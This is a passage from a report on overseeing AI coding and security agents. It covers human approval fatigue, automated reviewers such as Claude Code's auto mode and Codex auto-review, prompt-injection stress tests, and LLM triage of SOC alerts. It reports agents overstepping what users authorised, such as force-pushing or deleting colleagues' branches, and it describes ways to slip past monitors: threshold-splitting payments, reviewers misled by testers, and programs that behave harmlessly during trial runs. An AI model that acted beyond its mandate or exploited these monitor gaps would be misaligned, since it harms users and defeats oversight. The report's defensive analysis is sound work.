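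| What the agent didn't check | No step looked at whether anyone still uses the branches | A guess that looks like a fact |

"Resolved" means that software has replaced a pattern or a nickname with the things it refers to. A reviewer is much more likely to notice the misreading in a list of 14 names, most of them colleagues' work, than in the agent's search pattern. In Grigorev's case, the equivalent list would have included the live database.

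Software outside the model should fill in as much of this as possible. It can query the server for which branches match and who created them. A list written by the model may repeat the model's own mistake about which branches will be deleted. The last row is the hardest to automate because no program can list everything an agent failed to consider, but software can compare the agent's log with a short checklist for that type of action and report which checks are missing. Participants in the browser studies wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found, and one complained that two of the designs displayed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

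The approval request also has to be short enough to read. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that full logs overwhelmed people, while summaries hid errors. A reasonable compromise is to put the number of targets, their owners and any permanent loss at the top, with the original evidence one click away.

Concrete evidence of this kind may help. Wu and colleagues report that developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line comparisons of files before and after a change) were less likely to approve four types of risky action without close review. However, careful people may simply be more likely to inspect diffs. The experience with the green ticks suggests that a team should test a new request format on real reviewers before trusting it.

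Reviewers should be able to answer with more than yes or no. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. Without that distinction, the agent may try to delete the branches another way. A box for the reason would let the reviewer explain that "old branches" meant only the ones on their own machine.

### How well the remedies work

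**Reducing the number of requests** is the most obvious answer to approval fatigue, and the sandbox in Claude Code shows that it's feasible. An 84% cut would turn 50 prompts into eight. If fatigue caused all of the fall in the catch rate in Anthropic's study, that cut could raise the rate from about 5% to about 17%, but the reviewer would still miss about five out of six dangerous commands. Even fresh reviewers miss many of them, and reducing the number of requests can't fix that.

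Ting Yan's experiment is also discouraging. One group reviewed all 18 actions, while a second saw only the ten that a model had referred to them, including all seven that went too far. The second group blocked 53.9% of those seven, no more than the first. A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received about 11 requests each and blocked only about 40%. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask, and when it asked, they usually agreed. The experiment shows that a shorter queue doesn't automatically produce better decisions, but a day of 18 actions is probably too short to cause much fatigue, so it can't rule out a benefit over a working week.

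The choice of which approval requests to remove also matters. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated reviewers who became more likely to approve with each prompt. When the system asked only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that no longer triggered a request. Attackers could also split one large payment into several that were each too small to trigger a request, but a limit on the total prevented this. The simulations assumed that reviewers tire, but attackers could exploit actions that trigger no request even if reviewers stayed alert.

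**Review of plans.** A plan gives the reviewer fewer decisions to make and states the agent's intentions in ordinary language. If the agent in the branch case had proposed to "delete old branches from the team's server", the user could have corrected the scope before the agent touched anything. But a plan describes what the agent expects to find, so it can't reveal a problem that arises later, such as the outdated state file in Grigorev's case. The flowchart results also suggest that people approve a plan because its steps sound sensible. Plan review therefore helps catch misread instructions, but the team still needs a separate approval request for each irreversible action, listing its actual targets.

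A team can copy Anthropic's method and occasionally insert a dangerous test request that will never run. This measures how often the team's own reviewers catch such requests, which no approval log can show. A precise estimate takes a fair number of tests. If reviewers catch 15 out of 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

Tests may also improve reviewing, because they make dangerous requests less rare and give people feedback. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice could explain some of this increase, and the result after a visible failure suggests that the effect of any single reminder fades quickly, so tests would probably have to continue at irregular intervals. But every planted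 request takes up attention, and a reviewer who expects tests might treat a real attack as a test.

Adding a second approver helps modestly, provided the two people judge requests independently. If each catches 13.6% of dangerous requests, together they catch about 25%. If both are tired and each catches 5%, together they catch about 10%. If both read the same summary, they pick up the same false belief, and each may relax because the other is also checking. A second approver is more useful with different information, for example a database administrator who looks at the live system while the first reviewer looks at the request.

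In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven people in the advanced group and six in the beginner group. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A team should therefore send approval requests to someone who understands the system at risk, even if that person rarely uses agents.

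When no such person is available, the approval request has to describe consequences instead of commands, as the simulated assistant's requests did. If users can't judge those either, a fixed boundary like Claude Cowork's virtual machine is safer than asking for their approval.

### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users have partly moved away from approving individual steps. According to Anthropic's usage data, they approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) found a similar range of habits among 17 experienced developers, who set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results afterwards.

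Users who interrupt an agent can catch misreadings that a permission prompt would miss, because they see where a series of steps is heading. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, the most common reason. Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

This way of working requires the user to keep watching and to have enough technical knowledge to notice when something is wrong. Anthropic expects this to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once. Watching also can't replace a checkpoint before a fast, irreversible action such as a deletion.

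## Handing routine approvals to an automated reviewer

Because people catch few of the dangerous commands among the harmless ones, developers of coding agents have begun to let an automated reviewer handle routine approvals. The reviewer, a second language model, allows or blocks the agent's actions before they run. It doesn't get tired, but it can misread a command or an instruction just as the agent can.

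Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, is the best-documented example.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode first checks each action against fixed rules. File reads and searches run immediately because they change nothing. Actions that match a rule the user has written also run immediately, although auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, such as permission to run any Python program. Edits to files in the project folder run without review too, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control.

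Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to the reviewer. The reviewer model first gives a quick yes or no on whether to block the action, with an instruction to block if in doubt. If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, it receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final.

More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs or changing jobs the agent didn't create. The reviewer has to consider a command's real effect. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should evaluate what the script does.

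When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, so a false alarm usually loses it only one attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, which limits how often an agent can try variations of a forbidden command.

### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because an agent with a false belief could pass it on, for example by writing that "this target is definitely agent-owned". This helps keep the reviewer's judgment independent of the agent's, like the two separate keys that Saltzer and Schroeder describe.

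The reviewer doesn't see tool outputs either, because attackers can plant instructions in them. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address, the reviewer never reads it, but can see that the user didn't ask for the transfer. A separate filter scans tool outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning to suspicious text.

Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer the explanations and tool outputs, but it did worse on a test set of overeager actions. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

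A reviewer that isn't shown tool outputs can't check where a fact came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against prompt injection. It mainly makes honest mistakes harder to catch, because the evidence that a job belongs to a colleague is often in the output that the reviewer never sees.

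### The first results

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. The reviewer would have wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, compared with 8.5% for the fast filter alone.

A second test used 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. The full reviewer missed 17% of them, while the fast filter alone missed 6.6%. The slower reasoning removes most false alarms, but it also reverses some correct blocks. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out confidential data, the full reviewer missed 5.7%.

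With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which might be harder for a reviewer to recognise too.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocks are mistakes. If five of the 10,000 calls had been dangerous, the reviewer would have stopped about four of them and roughly 40 harmless calls. Sending every block to a person would soon recreate the approval fatigue that auto mode is meant to relieve.

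In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated a vague remark as consent. In one example, a user says "Clean up the PR", referring to a pull request (a set of changes offered to colleagues for review). The agent tries to force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. The reviewer identifies the force-push but wrongly concludes that the user authorised it. This is the same mistake the agent made, even though the reviewer never read the agent's reasoning. Anthropic tried to correct this with different prompts, but found none whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

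### An independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Its 128 prompts asked the agent to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart faulty services or delete stored files. The prompts varied in how specific they were, how many targets they seemed to cover and how much was at stake. Each case included both targets the user had authorised and similar ones that the agent had to leave alone.

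The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe ones.

| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the reviewer judged | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped review | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The edits that skipped review explain part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17%. When the agent couldn't find the command for deleting stored files, it often instead edited the project file that listed them. The test counted this as a deletion, but auto mode treated it as routine coding.

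But most of the gap comes from the choice of tasks, since the reviewer still missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it judged. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues built every task around a boundary that was easy to misjudge. They stress that their rate isn't comparable to Anthropic's and doesn't predict performance in normal use.

The result still matters for misreadings because they often begin with vague requests. Anthropic presents the deletion of remote branches recorded in its incident log as something auto mode would block, but in the stress test, 17 of the 22 unsafe actions in the branch tasks went through.

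Ji and colleagues suspect that the reviewer reacts to how many things a command affects and doesn't check whether the user authorised each one. It missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the prompt named a single target and 77.6% when the prompt covered a wide range. This evidence is weak because the mix of tasks also changed and the margins of error overlap, although Ji and colleagues state that they don't. The explanation is still plausible, since a reviewer that can't see who owns a branch can't check whether the agent may delete it.

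The test used one agent model, simulated commands and one run per prompt. Another language model judged the actions, and a person agreed with it in 44 of 50 cases. In many real systems, editing a list of stored files wouldn't delete the files themselves, but some project files do control live systems, as Grigorev's Terraform state file did.

Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a difference of about four tasks in 128. On requests this ambiguous, the April version added little protection.

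### Changes since the first version

Since August 2026, Anthropic has extended auto mode beyond individual and team users. It is now the built-in default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps the following week.

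Several changes address the weaknesses described above. A user who wants to lift a block now has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. To allow a force-push, for example, the user also has to name the branch. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, Claude Code checks the state of the project and shows the result to the reviewer. The agent can't distort this result because it comes from ordinary software. If a command would delete a whole folder but refers to it by a variable whose value the reviewer can't see, the reviewer blocks the command until it contains the exact path or the user names it.

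Terraform's "destroy" command is now on the default list of blocked actions. The block would have interrupted Grigorev's agent, though he might have approved the command anyway.

Other changes make auto mode more permissive. In March, the block rules covered pushing code directly to a project's main branch, but the current defaults normally allow it. A run with no user present used to stop when it reached the limit on blocked actions. Now the agent keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. Most edits in the project folder still skip review, so the gap that Ji and colleagues found remains.

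Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. This reduces interruptions, but a question such as "Do you mean the branches on the server too?" is often the easiest way to correct a misreading.

Users can set limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The reviewer rereads the conversation before each decision, so the limit disappears if compaction removes that message, as happened to Yue's instruction in OpenClaw. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must always hold.

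### Comparison with manual approval

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the planted commands (89.0%), far more than the testers did. The commands were clearly dangerous, so this result is weak evidence of how the reviewer handles a borderline action that a vague request might cover.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval involved harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database.

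The sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the difference may partly reflect the work people did in each. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do this, the agent will have more chances to cause serious harm in manual sessions. But auto mode sessions may run longer, which would give the agent more time to do damage.

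The percentages also cover only sessions that the safety system flagged, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the system flagged each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would affect 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate.

There is better evidence that the reviewer itself has improved. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Across all the attacks, the reviewer missed 7%, down from 12%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously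 caught.

### OpenAI's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's Codex combines an automated reviewer with its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent works freely inside the sandbox and the reviewer judges only requests to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. With manual approval, users would have faced requests for the other 720. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

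OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It missed 9.7%, compared with 17% for the first version of Anthropic's auto mode. These figures don't show which reviewer is better, because OpenAI invented its test cases and Anthropic took its cases from real sessions. OpenAI's reviewer also refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out. The refusal rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues attribute the extra misses mainly to cases that weren't serious enough to block.

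They also warn that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that it does not check actions inside the sandbox. An agent could therefore delete the wrong folder in its own workspace without review.

Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested both products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, repeating each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with the permission checks turned off, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. Automatic review made a clearer difference in Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and no review, and 5.83% of the time with review. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

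### What a person adds

If an automated reviewer misses 11% of dangerous commands, it seems sensible to have a person check the commands it allows. The results for the 1,053 commands suggest how much this check would help.

| | Person caught it | Person missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer caught it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer missed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

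People caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed. If people and the reviewer made errors independently, a command the reviewer missed would be no harder than usual for a person to catch. People would then be expected to catch 13.6% of the 116, or about 16, and a result as low as six would occur less than 1% of the time.

Together, the person and the reviewer caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the 89.0% the reviewer caught alone. If their errors had been independent, they would have caught about 90.5%.

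One likely reason is that some commands looked harmless to anyone who read them. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used, so a few unusually difficult ones could account for many of the shared misses.

The overlap also affects which reviews are worth paying for. In the earlier example of a possible $20,000 error, a review by someone with a 13.6% catch rate was worth $13.60. If the automated reviewer has already checked the action, the same human review is worth only about 57 cents. A $20 review would then be worth its cost only if the possible error would cost more than about $700,000.

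If two controls share blind spots, a team can't multiply their miss rates to predict how well they work together. Two controls that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if both missed the same actions. A team can measure the overlap by sending the same planted test requests to both. To reduce the overlap, the team needs a second control that has different information from the first or limits harm in a different way, as a sandbox does. A second human approver would likewise need different information from the first.

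### Judging a command by its effects

People and language models that see only the text of a command can't always tell what it will do, because a routine command can run instructions stored in another file. For example, "make clean" normally deletes files left over from building a program, but in some projects it could delete the source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that reviews an agent's commands. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, then runs the command in the container with the network disabled. Software records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which addresses it tried to contact. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model allows the command. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

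The researchers created 102 tasks in which a normal-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They paired each task with a harmless version that had the same request and command. In Claude Code with auto mode's built-in reviewer, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When Caper replaced that reviewer, the share fell to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2.0% of the harmless versions. On 682 tasks from another benchmark, SABER, the share that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

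These figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic normally runs it, because the test used another company's model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer. The harm in the 102 tasks was also hidden where a reviewer reading text was least likely to find it. But Caper and the built-in reviewer used the same models, so the test still shows the value of seeing a command's effects.

Extra caution did not make up for the lack of an effects report. Without the report, Caper's model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins and still allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. With it, the model blocked 1.0% of the twins and allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks. The trial run added about half a second to each allowed command.

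However, the report can carry text from untrusted files to the reviewer, the risk Anthropic avoids by withholding tool outputs. A malicious program might also detect the trial and act harmlessly until it ends. Wu, Chen and colleagues didn't test Caper against attackers who adapt in these ways.

Caper's snapshot, like any other, can't reverse effects outside the system it captures. If an agent asks a cloud provider to delete a database, a trial run with the network disabled will show the attempted connection but not what the provider would delete. Separate software has to look up which database the request targets, as it does for requests sent to a human reviewer.

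## Letting an agent close or escalate security alerts

An automated reviewer lets most of an agent's actions go ahead without anyone looking at them. Similarly, an agent that triages alerts in a SOC reads each alert, searches the SIEM for related activity, and either escalates the alert to an analyst or closes it without human review.

Letting an agent close security alerts without approval is risky, even though the agent only reads logs and changes no live system, because analysts may never look at a closed alert again. If the agent misreads an alert from a real attack and closes it, no person gets the chance to object. A wrong escalation does much less harm, because it takes up only a few minutes of an analyst's time and the analyst can correct it.

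SOCs consider this risk because they receive more alerts than their analysts can read. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Ignoring an alert is no safer than wrongly closing it, so it is fairer to compare a triage agent with an overloaded team than with a careful analyst who has unlimited time.

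Analysts make mistakes even when they review every alert. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulates analysts who judge 90% of attacks correctly. When they reviewed every alert instead of about one in eight, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks detected also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%. The size of the drop in detection follows from the assumed 90%, so the simulation illustrates the trade-off without showing how large it would be with real analysts.

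### Five agents on the same 1,247 alerts

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built ALERT-BENCH, a test of alert triage, in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM, which raised alerts as it would have at the time. During those days an attacker scanned a web server for hidden folders and for weaknesses in its WordPress software, among other things. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless.

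The agent starts with a single alert and has to decide what else to search for, which is closer to an analyst's job than being given the relevant evidence. Tsegai and colleagues tried five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with the same search tools and model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025.

| Method | How the agent reaches a decision | Attack alerts missed, out of 225 |
|---|---|---|
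| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a decision | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each guided by the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Three ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, then a review of its own decision | 115 (51.1%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, then checking questions that it writes and answers itself | 158 (70.2%) |

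The simplest method did best. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed the most attacks.

The agents often missed different alerts. All five missed the same 26 attack alerts, but at least one escalated each of the other 199. The evidence was therefore usually available, and whether an agent escalated an alert depended on how it looked for that evidence. A SOC could run all five and escalate an alert whenever any of them did, but it would still miss those 26 and would also send analysts 143 harmless alerts.

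### Where the investigations went wrong

The agents tended to treat an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches found a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. But a search can come back empty because the agent chose the wrong hour, machine or search term.

Across the five methods, agents closed 1,148 alerts without finding any records. Of those, 937 (82%) were harmless, the same percentage as in the whole sample. Closing alerts at random would have been right just as often, so the empty searches gave the agents almost no information.

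However, empty searches account for only some of the missed attacks. In 391 of the 602 missed attack alerts, the agent found records and closed the alert anyway.

Self-review made the agent's decisions less accurate. With Self-Refine, the agent changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 mistakes and reversing 79 correct decisions. With Chain-of-Verification, it corrected 25 mistakes and reversed 132 correct decisions. Self-Refine mostly led the agent to escalate alerts it had been about to close, while Chain-of-Verification mostly led it to close alerts it had been about to escalate. In 74 of the 95 changes under Self-Refine, the agent had retrieved no new record and was only reinterpreting what it already had.

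The agents also investigated no more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody checks the decision to close. The number of searches differed by at most 25% in either direction. With four of the five methods, the agents found fewer records before closing, partly because they often closed an alert after a search found nothing.

### AIDA: a decision, a challenge and a judge

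Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to correct these habits. It divides the investigation among four components, three of which are language models with separate instructions.

The Strategist decides what to search for and then commits to a proposed decision, citing the evidence for it. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and records the results in a log that nobody can overwrite. It marks failed searches differently from searches that found nothing.

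The Adversary reads the proposed decision and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, so that it doesn't adopt the same assumptions. It looks for evidence against the decision and for important missing facts. The Judge then weighs the two sides. It needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert, and either a positive explanation of why the activity is harmless or a sufficiently thorough investigation to close one. If something important is missing, it can order another round of searches, up to three rounds in all.

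In one case, a user's email account had seven logins in three minutes. The Strategist classified this as an automated attack with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that all the logins had succeeded, that they came from one address inside the company, and that an email program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven attack alerts (3.1%), compared with 91 for Direct-Prompt. It sent 230 alerts (18.4%) to analysts, and only 12 of those were harmless. Processing each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

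The challenge and the Judge contributed less to this than the design suggests. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist wanted to escalate. The Strategist had therefore already found all 218 attack alerts, and the review only reduced the false alarms from 43 to 12. The Judge never ordered a second round.

A smaller test supports the same conclusion. It used 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack. The Strategist working alone caught 50 of the 54, as many as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. It raised five false alarms, compared with the full system's one.

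Much of the improvement may therefore come from the Strategist's instructions. According to these instructions, a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm, finding nothing doesn't make an alert harmless, and the alert's own text may be the only trace of a scan. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. It would be worth testing how far similar instructions alone reduce missed attacks in a much simpler agent.

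AIDA's results also depend on the model it uses. AIDA did as well on the 300 alerts with the small open model Qwen3.5 9B as with GPT-4.1, but with Llama 3.1 8B it caught only five of the 54 attack alerts.

### A fixed rule would have done better

The attack in this sample was unusually easy to pick out. Two detection rules, both triggered when a web server rejects requests, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have beaten AIDA.

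| Method | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts sent to analysts | Total for analysts to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 1 | 135 |
| Any of the five agents escalates | 26 | 143 | 342 |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 | 230 |
| Fixed rule | 5 | 0 | 220 |

This weakens the case for AIDA. The hard part of triage is separating attacks from harmless activity that triggers the same rule, and the sample barely tests that. Outside the two kinds of web scan that dominate the sample, AIDA caught only one of five attack alerts. Five alerts are too few to support a conclusion, and three of AIDA's seven misses had log lines that also appeared in harmless activity, differing only in timestamps and process numbers.

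Nobody could have written the fixed rule without first seeing the answers, and on an ordinary network, broken links and search engines set off the same web-server errors every day. The agents had to judge each alert on its evidence, and the other five did this badly even though most of the attack alerts were of two conspicuous kinds.

Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on a second scenario from the same family of datasets, with a more varied attack. About 20 of the 337 alerts came from the attack, and AIDA missed one of them. For that alert, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan, so it found nothing but the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge agreed with the Strategist because they had the same incomplete evidence and the Adversary can't run its own searches.

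The share of alerts that reaches analysts would also differ in a real SOC, because most of AIDA's 230 escalations were attack alerts, which are far rarer in practice. On a day with 4,484 alerts, five of them real attacks, AIDA would escalate about 58 at the same error rates, and 53 of those would be false alarms. Analysts could still handle that number, but they would again be looking for a few attacks among many harmless alerts, and their attention would suffer.

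### Lost alerts and lost attacks

All these figures count alerts, but a SOC needs to know how many attacks it would miss. A single scan can set off hundreds of alerts, and an analyst who sees a few of them will probably discover the scan. An intruder who gains administrator rights may set off only one or two. The sample contained two alerts for this kind of intrusion, and AIDA closed one of them.

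In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure and used two of Google's Gemini models to triage its alerts. The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also lost some of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected, meaning that no alert about those attacks reached an analyst. The smaller model lost 17 and the newer Gemini 4 lost 12, so using a model newer than GPT-4.1 didn't solve the problem.

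A fixed policy helped much more. In Canale's final design, ordinary software scores each alert's risk before the model sees it, and the riskiest alerts go straight to analysts. The earlier stages also combine evidence better, so one attack tends to produce several alerts. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts whatever the model decided. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4, which missed none of them and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

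The model still closed 109 alerts that contained traces of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. On three new simulations, however, it left no alert open for four attacks. The policy reduces reliance on the model's judgement, but detecting some attacks still depends on it.

### Evidence from working SOCs

In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026), researchers at Baidu and East China Normal University, tested an agent on alerts from a large company's security operations center. They first ran a model without any company-specific guidance. On four types of alert, it caught between 77% and 100% of the threats.

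Their system, REFINE, then wrote instructions for each type from 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions on them. It allowed the agent to close alerts only if following the instructions led to no missed threats among those 100. If no version passed, every alert of that type would go to a person.

On 150 later alerts of each type, the agent caught every threat in three types, while closing between about a third and nearly all of the harmless alerts. In the fourth type, which concerned suspicious programs on computers, it caught 80.7% of threats, missing about 12 of 60, even though it had a perfect record on past alerts. The test treated the analysts' decisions as correct, so any attack they had wrongly closed counted as harmless.

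The longest field record is for an older kind of system, described in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025), that learns from analysts' past decisions. In a working security operations center, it reduced the alerts shown to analysts by 61% over six months, with a reported miss rate of 1.36% over millions of alerts. The system isn't a language-model agent that chooses its own searches, so its results provide a baseline for such agents to beat but don't show how well they would do.

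Companies that sell triage products publish more impressive figures, but these are marketing claims and rarely include a miss rate. The security company Rapid7 (2025) advertises a "99.93% benign alert closure rate". This could mean that the product closes 99.93% of harmless alerts, which doesn't measure how many attacks it misses, since a product that closed every alert would score 100%. If it instead means that 99.93% of closed alerts are harmless, then 700 of every million closed alerts are not. Another vendor, Dropzone AI, reports that its customers do 95% less manual investigation on average, which measures work saved rather than attacks caught.

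### A working procedure

The agent should have read-only access to the SIEM. It submits a decision, and separate software closes the alert if the agent is allowed to close that type. With these limits, the agent can't delete evidence it has misread or isolate a computer by mistake.

An agent should start without permission to close any alerts. For a trial period, it records what it would have done while analysts continue to handle every alert. The team then grants permission for one alert type at a time, judging the agent on alerts that were not used to write its instructions. Alerts about critical systems should go to a person whatever their type.

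The number of real attacks in the trial matters more than the number of alerts. One of REFINE's four alert types had only eight threats among its 100 past alerts, and an agent that misses a fifth of all threats would catch all eight about 17% of the time. To be reasonably sure the miss rate is below 1%, a team needs to see the agent catch about 300 attacks without a miss. Few SOCs have that many for any one alert type, so most would have to add simulated attacks or accept much weaker evidence.

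Rapid7 advises analysts to keep control over closing alerts and suggests starting AI classification with repeated failed logins, routine scans of the company's own systems and minor configuration errors. Routine scans are a good choice because the team can check them against a schedule. Repeated failed logins are riskier because an attacker guessing passwords also causes them.

Before software lets an agent close an alert, it can check that the agent's searches found at least one record and that the agent cited a record as evidence of a harmless cause. If not, the agent should search again, and if it still finds nothing, the alert should go to an analyst. The agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute for this check. Canale's policy let a model close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9, but the small models he trained himself gave 0.9 for every answer. The check also doesn't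 stop an attacker who writes an innocent explanation into the logs.

The agent should not be allowed to write suppression rules, which tell the SIEM to stop raising alerts that match a pattern. A wrong rule hides every later alert that matches it, not just one as a wrong closure does, and may leave nothing for anyone to re-check. If an agent notices that a backup program sets off 200 false alarms every night, it can propose a rule, but an engineer should decide how narrow the rule must be and when it expires.

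Analysts also need to re-check a random sample of closed alerts, without seeing the agent's decision or explanation until they have made their own decision. REFINE's design includes such checks, and the system rewrites its instructions from recent alerts after a single missed threat. It would be safer to also stop the agent from closing alerts of that type until the new instructions have passed a trial, and to reopen similar alerts it has closed since the last check that found no missed threats.

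Random checks reveal frequent errors more reliably than rare ones. AIDA closed 1,017 alerts, seven of them wrongly, so an analyst who re-checked 100 at random would have about an even chance of finding a mistake. If only one closed alert in 10,000 were wrong, that chance would be about 1%. The team should therefore check more of the closures that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm if wrong, such as those based on few records or involving administrator accounts.

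After each confirmed intrusion, the SOC can also search the closed alerts for the computers, accounts and addresses involved. Any alerts that belong to the attack were wrongly closed, and random checks would probably have missed them. They may show analysts where the intruder went first.

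## Letting an agent isolate computers, block addresses and disable accounts

Once triage finds a real attack, an agent can act within seconds to contain it. But if the agent misreads the evidence, it can act against an employee or server not involved in the attack.

An ordinary sandbox can't solve this problem, because containment actions are useful only on live systems. Blocking an attacker's address in a disposable copy of the network leaves the attacker connected to the real one. The agent therefore needs some authority over the company's real computers and accounts, and any boundary on it has to limit the kinds of action it can take and the targets it can choose.

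### How often agents contain the wrong target

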